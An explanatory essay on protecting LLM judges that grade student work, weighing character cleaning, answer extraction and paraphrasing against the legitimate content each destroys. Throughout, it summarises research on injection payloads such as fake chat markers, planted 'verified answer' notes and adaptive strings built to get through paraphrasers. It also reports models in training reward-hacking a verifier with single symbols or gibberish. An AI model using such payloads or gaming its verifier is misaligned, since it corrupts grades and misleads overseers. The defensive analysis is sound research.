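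Replacement can also keep a correct answer from being marked wrong. A student with a Russian keyboard may type the Cyrillic х where the reference answer has a Latin x, and a judge that compares the two strictly would return NO. Replacing the letter is safe if the question has already established that x is the variable. A general replacement table doesn't take the question into account, so it can't distinguish this case from that of the student who meant newtons.

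### Collapsing spaces

Another of RAID's attacks inserts extra spaces between words. A cleaner can reverse this by replacing each run of spaces with a single space. Before Shill and Nandi added this step, the nine detectors kept between 0% and 92% of their normal detection rate on the attacked texts, and afterwards they kept 90% to 100%. The step had a drawback even for English, since one detector then wrongly flagged more clean human documents.

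Altıntaş and colleagues point out that repeated spaces can be especially meaningful in code. Python is the clearest case, because it uses indentation to decide which lines belong to a loop. This function correctly adds up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result += n
    return result
```

If a student indents the last line by four more spaces, the function returns after the first number, which is a common beginner's mistake. Collapsing the spaces turns the correct and the mistaken program into the same text:

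```python
def total(numbers):
 result = 0
 for n in numbers:
 result += n
 return result
```

Python can't run this, so an evaluator that executes the code would fail both students. A language model that only reads it might infer what the student intended and would probably give both students the mark. The cleaner removed no visible characters, but it deleted the only evidence that could distinguish the two students' answers.

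Cleaning harms prose less, but a cleaner that also removes line breaks will damage poems, tables and any essay whose rubric gives points for paragraphs.

### Deleting chat markers

Chat systems mark the boundaries between turns with special tokens. If a submission contains the text of one of these tokens, carelessly written software may convert it into the token itself. The judge then receives a prompt in which the student's answer seems to have ended and the judge's reply seems to have begun, perhaps with the verdict already filled in.

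Deleting the markers stops this and loses almost nothing in most subjects, but it fails when the subject is the markers themselves. If a computing course asks which marker ends a user's turn in a particular model's format, the correct answer is the marker, so the cleaner deletes it and the judge receives a blank. A program that prepares prompts for a chat model would also lose part of a line.

How much the deletion helps depends on the judge. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu filtered the attacker's list of strings in one test and cleaned the strings as a real sanitizer would in another. In both tests, an attack string replaced the student's entire answer. They counted a false acceptance whenever at least one string on the list changed a judge's NO to a YES.

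The filtering test excluded every string that contained a special symbol, a speaker's label, a heading such as one for the reference answer, or a verdict word. With the remaining strings, false acceptances fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, a model built for marking mathematics, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model. So most of Omni-Judge's weakness was to recognizable markers and labels, while ordinary text was enough to fool Qwen3-30B.

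This filter was meant to identify which kinds of string caused the false acceptances. It could not serve as a sanitizer because it discards any string containing words like "answer" or "yes", which honest solutions often contain.

The cleaning test was closer to what a service would do. Li, Wu and Liu stripped special markers from each string, standardized its spaces and gave the result to Qwen3-30B. The false acceptance rate was 96% without cleaning and 97% with it, a difference they attributed to sampling. They did not run this test on Omni-Judge, so the drop to 1.4% is only indirect evidence of what cleaning might achieve there. A cleaner that left ordinary words in place would probably achieve less.

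Li, Wu and Liu argue that no cleaner can remove the rest of Qwen3-30B's weakness without also deleting legitimate content. When the whole answer was one of their strings, an everyday English word followed by a comma, the judge output YES instead of NO on 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Deleting that word wherever it occurs would alter many honest solutions, and other ordinary phrases would still get a YES. The judge accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers, so a test on correct answers alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

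An attack can also imitate the operator's prompt without any special marker. Li, Wu and Liu tried ten such payloads on a judge called general-verifier, using plain headings similar to the judge's own for the reference answer and the student's answer. At least one payload succeeded on 32 of 100 competition mathematics problems. Students write headings too, so a rule against them would also affect honest work.

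Deleting characters cannot protect a judge that accepts empty answers. When Li, Wu and Liu used the unprotected Qwen3-30B judge to train a small model, 11,594 of the 13,190 false acceptances they counted were for empty answers. A character cleaner can also produce an empty text if a student submits nothing but markers, and a judge with this weakness may accept it. A service should check whether the cleaned text is empty before it calls the judge.

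These rates overstate the danger to a grading service, because few cheating students would submit a single word. Li, Wu and Liu also tested a more realistic attack, in which they added strings to the end of a wrong solution. At least one string succeeded on 23% of questions with Qwen3-30B and on 58.1% with Omni-Judge, though the lists of strings were not the same as in the filtering test. Omni-Judge, the judge that cleaning is more likely to help, was also the more vulnerable of the two to this attack. We don't know whether cleaning would lower the 58.1% rate, because Li, Wu and Liu tried filtering and cleaning only on replaced answers.

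### Choosing operations for each kind of submission

Cleaning can undo an attack and still permanently lose information. Stripping zero-width characters restored nearly every attacked document, but nobody can be sure where the non-joiners were in a cleaned Persian essay. Similarly, a reader who sees 102 in cleaned text can't be sure whether it was originally 10².

Cleaning is reversible if the cleaner records what it changes. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how characters affect research on text collections, describes NFKC as destructive but uses it because the lost details can be stored in metadata attached to the text. For a short answer, the record could be a list of positions and original characters, which takes little storage. A teacher can use it to reconstruct the original after a complaint, but the judge still reads only the cleaned version unless the service passes the record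 along.

Shill and Nandi recommend stripping zero-width characters and collapsing spaces, and say neither has a downside. That is fair advice for English prose, which is close to what they tested, but a service that marks several subjects needs different settings for each.

| Submission | Nearly free | Likely to remove legitimate signal |
|---|---|---|
| English essay | NFC, stripping zero-width characters, collapsing spaces within a line | NFKC if there are footnote numbers, look-alike tables if there are Greek or Russian quotations |
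| Mathematics or physics in English | NFC, stripping zero-width characters | NFKC, deleting combining marks, look-alike tables |
| Python code | Deleting chat markers, unless the program handles them | Collapsing the spaces at the start of a line |
| Essay in Persian, Malayalam or Sinhala | NFC | Stripping every joiner |
| Answer about chat formats | NFC, stripping zero-width characters | Deleting chat markers |

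For the last kind of submission, the service may not need to delete anything. Many tokenizers have a setting that treats a typed marker as ordinary characters. The judge can then read the marker in the student's answer, but the software no longer treats it as the end of a turn. The words around the marker may still persuade the judge.

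## Extracting only the final answer

Unlike a character cleaner, which passes on nearly everything the student wrote, an extractor passes on only the final answer. This leaves little room for a payload, but a correct answer is also lost if the extractor can't find or read it.

### How an extractor works

The first step is to find the final answer. Language models that solve mathematics problems usually put it inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a box. The evaluation code in *SVR* (2026), which trains models to check their own answers, looks for the last boxed expression in a marked answer block and searches the whole response if that block has no usable one. *Omni-R1* (2026) looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:" instead. A school could avoid the search by giving students a separate box for the final answer.

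The second step converts the answer to a standard form by removing formatting and, where possible, turning the text into a number or formula. The evaluator then compares the result with the reference answer. A rule-based verifier uses fixed rules, and the one in *SVR* accepts an answer if the cleaned strings match, the numbers differ by no more than 0.00001, or the answers match as fractions. A model-based verifier is a language model that decides whether the two answers are equivalent.

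### What it keeps out and what it throws away

In the earlier example, a student answered 2⁻⁴ instead of 2⁻³ and added that a teacher had approved it. If the service extracts only the contents of the answer box, the judge compares 2⁻⁴ with 2⁻³ and never reads the sentence about the teacher. The extractor doesn't have to recognize the payload, so rewording it won't help the student.

Extracting only the final answer doesn't remove a payload placed inside the answer box. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced the extracted answers to 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of payload. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model acting as verifier, accepted 44.4% of the payloads made of empty symbols, such as a lone "{", and 77.9% of those written as an explanation of the answer. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of any of the six kinds in the main comparison.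 Restricting the box to digits and mathematical symbols would exclude most sentences, but it would also exclude valid answers written in words, such as "one half".

If the service falls back to sending the judge the full submission whenever the answer box is empty, a cheating student can leave the box empty so that the judge sees everything else they wrote.

Extraction also discards legitimate content. Without the working, a judge can't tell when a correct result came from a wrong argument. The extractor may drop a condition, such as "provided x is not negative" after a student simplifies √(x²) to x. If a student solves x² = 9 and boxes 3 and −3 separately, an extractor that takes the last box returns only −3.

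An evaluator needs to see the question to judge whether an answer can omit its unit. In an example from *AutoVerifier* (2026), the question asks for a torque in newton meters, the reference is 6.79 Nm and the answer is 6.79. The rule accepts the bare number because the question already specifies the unit. If the question hadn't specified one, the same number would be incomplete.

Converting answers to a standard form can also hide what a question was testing. If students have to factor x² − 9, the correct answer is (x − 3)(x + 3). But a verifier that checks only for mathematical equivalence will also accept x² − 9 from a student who copied the expression without factoring it.

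### Following one half through the steps

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair die lands on an even number, and the reference answer is 1/2. All the students in this table are right:

| What the student typed | Step that can fail | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
| So it's 1/2 (outside the box) | Finding the answer | Nothing |
| `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | Cutting it out | `\frac{1` |
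| 50% | Parsing it | 50, or nothing |
| one half | Parsing it | Nothing |
| 0.5 | Comparing it with 1/2 | 0.5, judged different |

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives real examples of most of these failures. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard whose mathematics test expected each answer in a fixed closing sentence. The old software found no answer when a model ended with "So it's" and the fraction 1/9, or when a model put the number 5 in a box.

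Cutting an answer short is harder to notice because what remains may be valid. A simple pattern that stops at the first closing brace truncates the boxed fraction in the table, which is why *SVR* matches opening and closing braces. The old leaderboard software reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0, which is a valid number but the wrong answer.

Parsing fails when the software isn't built to handle the form an answer takes. The old leaderboard software could not parse "100%", and few rules would cover "one half" unless someone had anticipated it. The reference answer goes through the same parser, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing can alter it too. A damaged reference could make every correct answer to that question fail.

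The comparison can go wrong even after both answers have been parsed correctly. The old software treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. The usual remedy is to allow a small difference between the answers, but this can accept wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a verifier that allows a relative difference of 0.01%. The verifier rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, so a student who counted 10,001 arrangements instead of 10,000 would be marked correct.

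Algebraic answers are even harder to compare. A sum of whole numbers might have the reference answer n(n+1)/2, and a student might write n²/2 + n/2. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives this pair to a model-based verifier as an example of equivalent answers. A rule-based verifier needs software that can do the algebra, and even then it may not recognize the notation. Huang and colleagues report a case where the rules rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference was the equivalent C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n.

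Many rejections have simpler causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and tested four rule-based verifiers on the results. The share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the verifiers were Hugging Face's Math-Verify library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. One setting accepted all 20 answers with a percent sign, and the other accepted none. Both rejected 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction if a period followed it. With the library's default setting, 93% of the failures on forms it was meant to handle came from spacing and punctuation.

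Xin chose the mix of rewrites, so these percentages can't predict how many students would lose marks. But they show that "we used Math-Verify" is not enough information to reproduce a grade.

### How often rules reject correct answers

The studies use extraction because it makes answers easier to check. They do not measure how well it defends against attacks, and none of those described here compares attacks on the same judge with and without it. They provide much better evidence about lost answers than about security.

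Huang and colleagues measured false rejections on answers that a strong open model gave to questions from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

| Rule-based verifier | Correct mathematics answers rejected, by dataset | Correct science answers rejected |
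|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 8–22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5–14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5–12% | 53% |

When these verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct at least 98% of the time. They wrongly rejected correct answers from strong models more often than from weak ones, partly because the strong models solved harder questions whose answers were more complicated. A school that graded this way might likewise reject more correct answers from its best students.

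In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with rejected answers instead. They had a model answer questions four times each from a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and kept about 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models then rechecked those answers. Both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake.

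That figure is the share of the verifier's rejections that are mistaken, not the share of correct answers it rejects, though the paper's abstract applies it to the model's responses in general. Suppose a verifier accepts 900 correct answers and rejects 100 others, of which 38 are correct. Then 38% of its rejections are mistakes, but it has rejected only about 4% of the correct answers.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. In one case, the model answered "odd" and the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Another example was 3,14 for 3.14, a difference that could make a student from a country with decimal commas lose marks. Some of the other examples are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%, but a teacher who had asked for two decimal places would disagree.

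### Rescoring a leaderboard

Such losses affected the ranking of models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which included a mathematics test of 1,324 difficult problems. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the test's old extraction and comparison software with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points.

The damage had been uneven, which the average does not show. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek scores nearly tripled, mainly because those models usually put their answers in a box that the old software could not read. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the front. On the overall leaderboard, which included other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

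The old software changed the ranking because it penalized a way of presenting answers that models from the same family shared. If it had taken the same number of points from every model, the ranking would not have changed. Students whose teacher prefers an unusual notation could be similarly penalized.

The problem had been visible for months. In July 2024, invalid-access (2024) asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* why a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had scored only 2.72 on the test, and another user wondered whether it was a parsing error. The score was suspicious only because people already expected more from that model, and an unknown model with the same score would just have looked bad at mathematics.

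The rescoring compared two programs, and nobody re-marked the answers by hand, so some of the added points may be wrong. It also changed what the test measured. The models had seen five examples of the required closing sentence, and a benchmark for following instructions could reasonably have penalized those that ignored it, but Hugging Face wanted to measure mathematics. It has since archived the leaderboard.

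### Strict rules or a model

A model-based verifier can interpret "one half" without a rule for it. Huang and colleagues combined this type with a rule-based verifier, using the model to check only the answers that the rules had rejected. Across the models they tried, this typically recovered about three more correct answers in every hundred, and at least 95% of accepted answers were still correct.

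They then used the combination to train another model, which averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when only the rules gave rewards. Xu and colleagues used a similar arrangement and raised one model's average from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from one of their four benchmarks, a set of 250 questions chosen because the answers were hard to check. On the other three, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the training answers were hard to verify.

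Next, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to be a better verifier. On the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones instead of 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the fine-tuning also made the verifier easier to fool. After about 450 steps, a model trained with this verifier had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier rewarded, and the model's real performance collapsed.

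Applying the rules first doesn't prevent this, because any answer they don't accept goes on to the model. A payload such as "{" doesn't match any reference answer, so it always reaches the model. A grading service that works this way would be about as easy to fool as its model.

One verifier in the study, xVerify-3B-Ia, did well on both counts. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It recognized 78% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, and none of the six main kinds of payload succeeded more than 1.1% of the time. Training with it showed no sign of the same collapse. Huang and colleagues recommend this type of verifier, though their training experiment covered only one such model.

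Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers and model-based verifiers mostly by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions. In one study they cite, a language model made more errors of both kinds than a rule-based verifier. The language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, while the rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In another study, a reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

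### Why a lost mark matters more in a school

Research on training tends to treat false rejection as the milder error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added faults to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common LaTeX marker, the model being trained stopped using the marker and eventually performed about as well as it would have without the fault. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write useless code and its real score fell to nearly zero.

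A model in training can adapt because it gets thousands of attempts with a reward after each. A student taking one exam can't find out that the software rejects answers that end in a period, so the student loses a mark where the model would only have been delayed. Students also can't discover a payload by trial and error unless the service lets them resubmit, but they can hear about one from somebody else.

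A grading service can lose answers in the same ways these studies found, since a parser that fails on the answer "50%" will do so whoever typed it. The failure rates may differ, because the studies measured them on language models, which usually write LaTeX and put their answers in boxes, while students may type "1/2 I think".

A service can at least avoid marking every extraction failure as a NO. *AutoVerifier* abstains when an answer contains several final numbers, an unsupported unit or an expression it can't parse. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) marks a response as "extraction-failed" if none of its patterns match, then leaves it out of the data. A school can't leave a student out, but it can send those answers to a teacher. This would catch "one half" and the answer outside the box, but not 50% if the parser had turned it into 50, because nothing would trigger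 an abstention.

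## Paraphrasing and retokenizing the submission

An essay has no final answer to extract, so a service that wants to protect its essay judge needs a sanitizer that keeps the whole argument. The service could have another model paraphrase the essay and let the judge mark the paraphrase. Paraphrasing is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording while preserving the student's argument.

### How new wording can break an attack

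Suppose a student ends an essay with twenty word fragments that an automated search has found to raise the judge's score. A paraphraser can remove this attack without detecting it. The string has no meaning to restate, so the paraphraser will probably leave it out. Even if most of the string survives, changing a few fragments may be enough to stop it from raising the score.

A faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning of a payload written in plain English, so the judge would still read, for example, that a teacher has already checked the essay and that it deserves full marks. The paraphraser is also a language model, so it may obey an instruction in the essay instead of restating it. An operator could tell the paraphraser to leave out anything addressed to the grader, but the paraphraser would then have to decide what to delete and could remove honest text by mistake.

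### What paraphrasing did for chatbots

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used paraphrasing to protect chatbots rather than judges. The idea came from image recognition, where a generative model re-creates a picture before the classifier processes it. The attack was a jailbreak, which gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. An automated search found a string of 20 tokens, which the attack added to a harmful request. ChatGPT then paraphrased the whole prompt before the chatbot received it.

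| Chatbot | Harmful request alone | With the attack string | With the string, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

The percentages are the share of harmful requests that succeeded. For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Alpaca answered almost every harmful request even without an attack, so the defense had few refusals to restore. Alpaca's rate fell to 88% because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead.

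Jain and colleagues count these refusals as a possible second benefit, but in a school the refusals would be a fault. If a student writes a history essay about a massacre and the paraphraser declines to restate it, the judge will receive the refusal and grade it as if it were the student's essay.

Paraphrasing also made the chatbots worse at answering honest prompts. On AlpacaEval, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. In rare cases, ChatGPT answered the prompt instead of restating it. Vicuna then received the answer as if the user had written it, and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that this caused part of the drop.

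They also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. That may be enough for a short request, but an operator who used the same limit would cut off most of an essay.

The 10% to 15% loss was measured on instructions, so it is a poor guide to how many wrong marks paraphrasing would cause. A chatbot can usually give the same good answer to an instruction worded in several ways, but an evaluator has to judge the text itself, and a change that would be harmless in a request can alter what the student has claimed.

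Because of the loss in quality, Jain and colleagues recommend combining paraphrasing with a detector. The service would paraphrase only the submissions that the detector flags. An honest student whose essay was wrongly flagged would still get a mark, but it would be based on the paraphrase.

### An attacker who knows about the paraphraser

An informed attacker can first find a payload that works on the target model, then find a second string that makes the paraphraser output that payload exactly. The attacker submits the second string, and the target model receives the payload.

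Using the same kind of automated search as the original attack, Jain and colleagues found a string of apparent nonsense that made Llama-2-7B-chat, acting as the paraphraser, return all ten tokens of a payload correctly. The search needs access to the paraphraser's internals, and Jain and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder without it. Attackers have this access if a service uses a well-known open model as its paraphraser and they can work out which one.

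An attacker who can see scores may not need access to a model's internals. Kaneko raised the scores of AI paper reviewers by generating paraphrases of an abstract, having the reviewer score each one, and using the results to write the next batch, with 2,048 queries per paper. An attacker could run the same loop against a reviewer with a paraphraser in front of it, and the loop would then favor wording whose effect survives paraphrasing. Few students could submit an essay 2,048 times, but a model in training makes far more attempts than that, so it could learn to get past both the paraphraser and the reviewer.

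### Splitting the text into different pieces

Retokenizing aims to disrupt an attack without changing any words. Many tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge common neighbors into longer pieces. Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of these merges. The word "studying" might then reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of one piece. An attack string found by automated search may depend on particular pieces, so splitting the text differently could stop it from working.

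Skipping 40% of the merges protected Vicuna and Guanaco better than the other settings tried. The win rate in this table is how often AlpacaEval's judge preferred the chatbot's answer to a reference answer.

| Chatbot | Attack success, normal pieces | Attack success, retokenized | Win rate, normal pieces | Win rate, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 53.2% | 48.9% |

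A third chatbot, Falcon, got no protection. For Vicuna, retokenizing reduced quality almost as much as paraphrasing did, and half the attacks still worked, compared with one in twenty after paraphrasing.

Jain and colleagues also tried an attack designed for this defense, a string of single characters separated by spaces, which a tokenizer can't split any further. It did no better than the original attack against Vicuna and Guanaco when their input was retokenized. But retokenization also raised the rate at which Vicuna answered harmful requests containing no attack, from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had learned to refuse requests split into the usual tokens and refused less reliably when the tokens changed. A judge trained to ignore planted instructions might have the same weakness.

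Retokenizing helps a grading service because it preserves every character, so the sanitizer can't correct a student's arithmetic or drop the word "not". An ideal judge would lose nothing, but a real judge is hampered by having to read the text in unfamiliar pieces. Retokenizing also requires control over the judge's tokenizer. A service that rents its judge from another company usually lacks that control, because it sends plain text and the company's software splits it into tokens.

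### Paraphrasing before an authorship check

Shill and Nandi tested paraphrasing as a defense for detectors of AI-written text. They reasoned that an attacker can craft a document to get past a detector but can't control how a paraphraser will rewrite it. They took 100 human documents, 100 machine documents, and versions of the machine documents that had already been through a paraphrase attack, and generated five paraphrases of each document.

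AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, fell from 0.95 on the original documents to 0.81 on the paraphrases. On the attacked documents, which the defense was supposed to help with, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77. A simpler detector's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

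Before paraphrasing, machine documents averaged 4.56 on Fast-DetectGPT's scale and human documents averaged −0.24. Afterwards the averages were −0.50 and −1.68, so the gap shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. Shill and Nandi conclude that a paraphraser's output reflects the paraphraser and not the original writer. The paraphrased machine documents also scored lower on average than the untouched human ones, so a detector that kept its old threshold would have missed many of them.

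The scores don't always move in this direction. In the main part of the study, the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote both the human and the machine documents. One version of Fast-DetectGPT then flagged 20% of the human documents as machine-written, at a threshold that had flagged 1% of them before paraphrasing. Eight of the nine detectors separated the two groups significantly worse than before.

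That comparison is close to sanitization, which rewrites everyone's text. Comparing paraphrased machine documents with untouched human ones made the results look much better, and AUROC appeared to rise for five of the nine detectors. An operator who tests a paraphraser only on attacked submissions could be misled in the same way.

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GradEscape*, report that the same defense worked. GradEscape is a small model that lightly edits AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human writing. When another language model paraphrased every text before detection, the share of AI-written texts that escaped fell to about 20%. Meng and colleagues think the detectors were vulnerable because their training data contained different styles of expression, and that paraphrasing gives every text a similar style.

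The two results are compatible. Light edits are fragile, so a paraphraser can destroy them, as it did the attack strings in the chatbot experiment. But the escape rate covers only AI-written texts, so a detector that labeled every text machine-written would have an escape rate of zero while wrongly flagging every honest student's work. Shill and Nandi measured both AI-written and human-written texts, which makes their test the better guide to what a school would lose.

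### Paraphrasing papers before review

Kaneko tested paraphrasing as a defense against attacks on AI reviewers of scientific papers. After the attack found an abstract that raised the score, he had a model paraphrase it again before the review. The score fell but stayed above its original level. Since a defender may not know which part an attacker has changed, he also tried paraphrasing between one and ten randomly chosen paragraphs other than the abstract. This helped less, although the effect grew with the number of paragraphs.

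It is odd that this second version helped at all, because it left the attacked abstract unchanged. The attack may have worked only in combination with the surrounding text, or paraphrasing those paragraphs may lower scores in general, in which case honest authors would lose marks too. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same test on unattacked papers.

Kaneko did measure what paraphrasing does to the abstracts of unattacked papers, as a baseline for his attack. These are the average scores for four of the five conferences whose review forms he used:

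| Conference and scale | Original | Plain paraphrase | After the attack, by attacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

Plain paraphrasing raised the average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points, a small gain compared with the attack's. Even this may overstate what a sanitizer would do. Kaneko says only that the baseline sampled as many paraphrases as the attack did, about 250 per abstract. If he reported the highest-scoring paraphrase, most of the gain could come from that selection, and a sanitizer that paraphrases once would add less. If he reported the average, the gain is a fair estimate for a single paraphrase.

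Kaneko also included only papers that the AI reviewers had scored below half of the maximum, so we can't tell from the baseline whether a paraphraser would raise or lower the score of a strong paper. A paraphraser might well make a good abstract duller even if it improves weak ones.

### When the verdict moves and the meaning doesn't

A paraphrase could keep every fact in a submission and still change the mark. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this weakness to defend chatbots against automated jailbreaks that run over several turns. After each turn, the attacker's own judge scores how harmful the chatbot's reply was, and the attacker uses the score to improve the next prompt. D-Judge rewrites the reply before the judge sees it, so that the meaning stays the same but the score is misleading.

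To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues collected pairs of replies with the same meaning but different harmfulness scores. They then generated several rewrites of each reply and trained the model to prefer those that kept the meaning but that a judge scored as more harmful. A separate check compares the meaning of each rewrite with the original. Against five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, D-Judge had the lowest average attack success rate of the defenses they compared. The chatbot's performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same.

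Gong and colleagues trained their rewriter to change scores, which ordinary paraphrasers aren't trained to do, so their results can't show how often a paraphrased essay would get the wrong mark. But D-Judge's rewrites mislead judges even though they have to pass a check that they mean the same as the original. An operator who accepts paraphrases only after a similar check could therefore still end up with wrong marks.

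Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured the effect of tone on current judges. He used 150 pairs of answers from CALM, an earlier collection of tests for judge bias, in which one answer is better than the other. CALM also supplies versions of the better answer rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone. The table shows how often the judge's verdict stayed the same when a rewrite replaced the original:

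| Judge | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31% | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 9% | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking | 9% | 29% | 42% |

Most verdicts changed, even with the strongest judges. To check whether the rewrites had damaged the answers, Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 each compare every rewrite with its original, and kept only those where both models found the substance and the final answer unchanged. The results on these rewrites differed from the results on the full set by at most a few points. Both models were also among the judges being tested, but comparing two texts for content is a different task from choosing the better one.

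Randomness is also an unlikely explanation, because the same four judges kept 91% to 98% of their verdicts when the worse answer was rewritten in a cheerful tone.

It seems hard to justify reversing nine verdicts in ten on the grounds that an angry answer is less helpful. The judges' instructions mentioned helpfulness only after correctness and following the user's request, and a change of tone affects neither of those.

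A typical paraphraser is more likely to make an angry essay calm than to make a calm one angry. If tone isn't part of the mark, this could make the judge fairer by removing something it should ignore, though Subramanian didn't test this. But if the assignment was to write a furious letter to a newspaper, the paraphraser would remove the anger the student was supposed to express.

The same study suggests that paraphrasing now has less to protect against, at least with strong judges. Subramanian added a note to the worse answer telling the evaluator that this answer had been verified and should win. With the four judges in the table, the note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as evidence against the answer. The note appeared only on the worse answer, so it was a reliable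 clue in this test, and a paraphraser that dropped it would have removed that clue.

Weaker judges still need protection from the note, which reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. But the note is in plain English, so a faithful paraphrase would preserve its claim.

### Four kinds of damage

Paraphrasing can damage an honest submission in four ways, and an operator may need to guard against some of them and not others. These are invented examples:

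| Damage | What the student wrote | What a paraphraser might return |
|---|---|---|
| Lost precision | The drug may help patients over 60, but not those with asthma. | The drug helps older patients. |
| Lost form | Seven silent swans swam south. | Seven swans moved quietly southward. |
| Silent repair | 7 × 8 = 54, so the hall has 54 seats. | The hall has 56 seats, because 7 × 8 = 56. |
| Added polish | There was less rain. Prices fell. The farmers left. | Squeezed by drought and falling prices, the farmers left. |

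The paraphrase in the drug example loses precision by changing "may help" to "helps" and "over 60" to "older", and by dropping the exception for asthma. A paraphraser might make these changes because each one makes the sentence shorter and smoother. Similar rewording can turn "at least five" into "more than five" in a mathematics answer and make a correct inequality wrong.

In Kaneko's study, three doctoral students compared original and rewritten abstracts and scored them 2 for exactly the same meaning, 1 for partly different and 0 for completely different. Plain paraphrases averaged 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5, depending on the student. If nobody gave a 0, the students saw a partial change of meaning in 20%, 30% and 50% of the abstracts. Meng and colleagues also complain that paraphrasing tools lose key details and that users can't control how much the tools change.

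Paraphrasing occasionally removes all of a text's content. One of the paraphrased documents in Shill and Nandi's data contained only an ellipsis. They had to drop it because one of their detectors couldn't score it, but an LLM judge could well have returned an ordinary verdict.

The sentence about the swans answers an exercise in alliteration, where every word has to start with the same letter. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but loses the alliteration, so it fails the exercise. Paraphrasing causes the same problem for poems, summaries with a word limit, grammar drills, and any program graded on how the student wrote it.

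Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, measured how much of a text's form is lost when it is rewritten. They trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from the abstract of an English-language paper. Published abstracts contain few errors, so the clues are mostly subtle habits, such as how often a writer uses articles or subordinate clauses. They then had three language models rewrite the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to a full edit for fluency.

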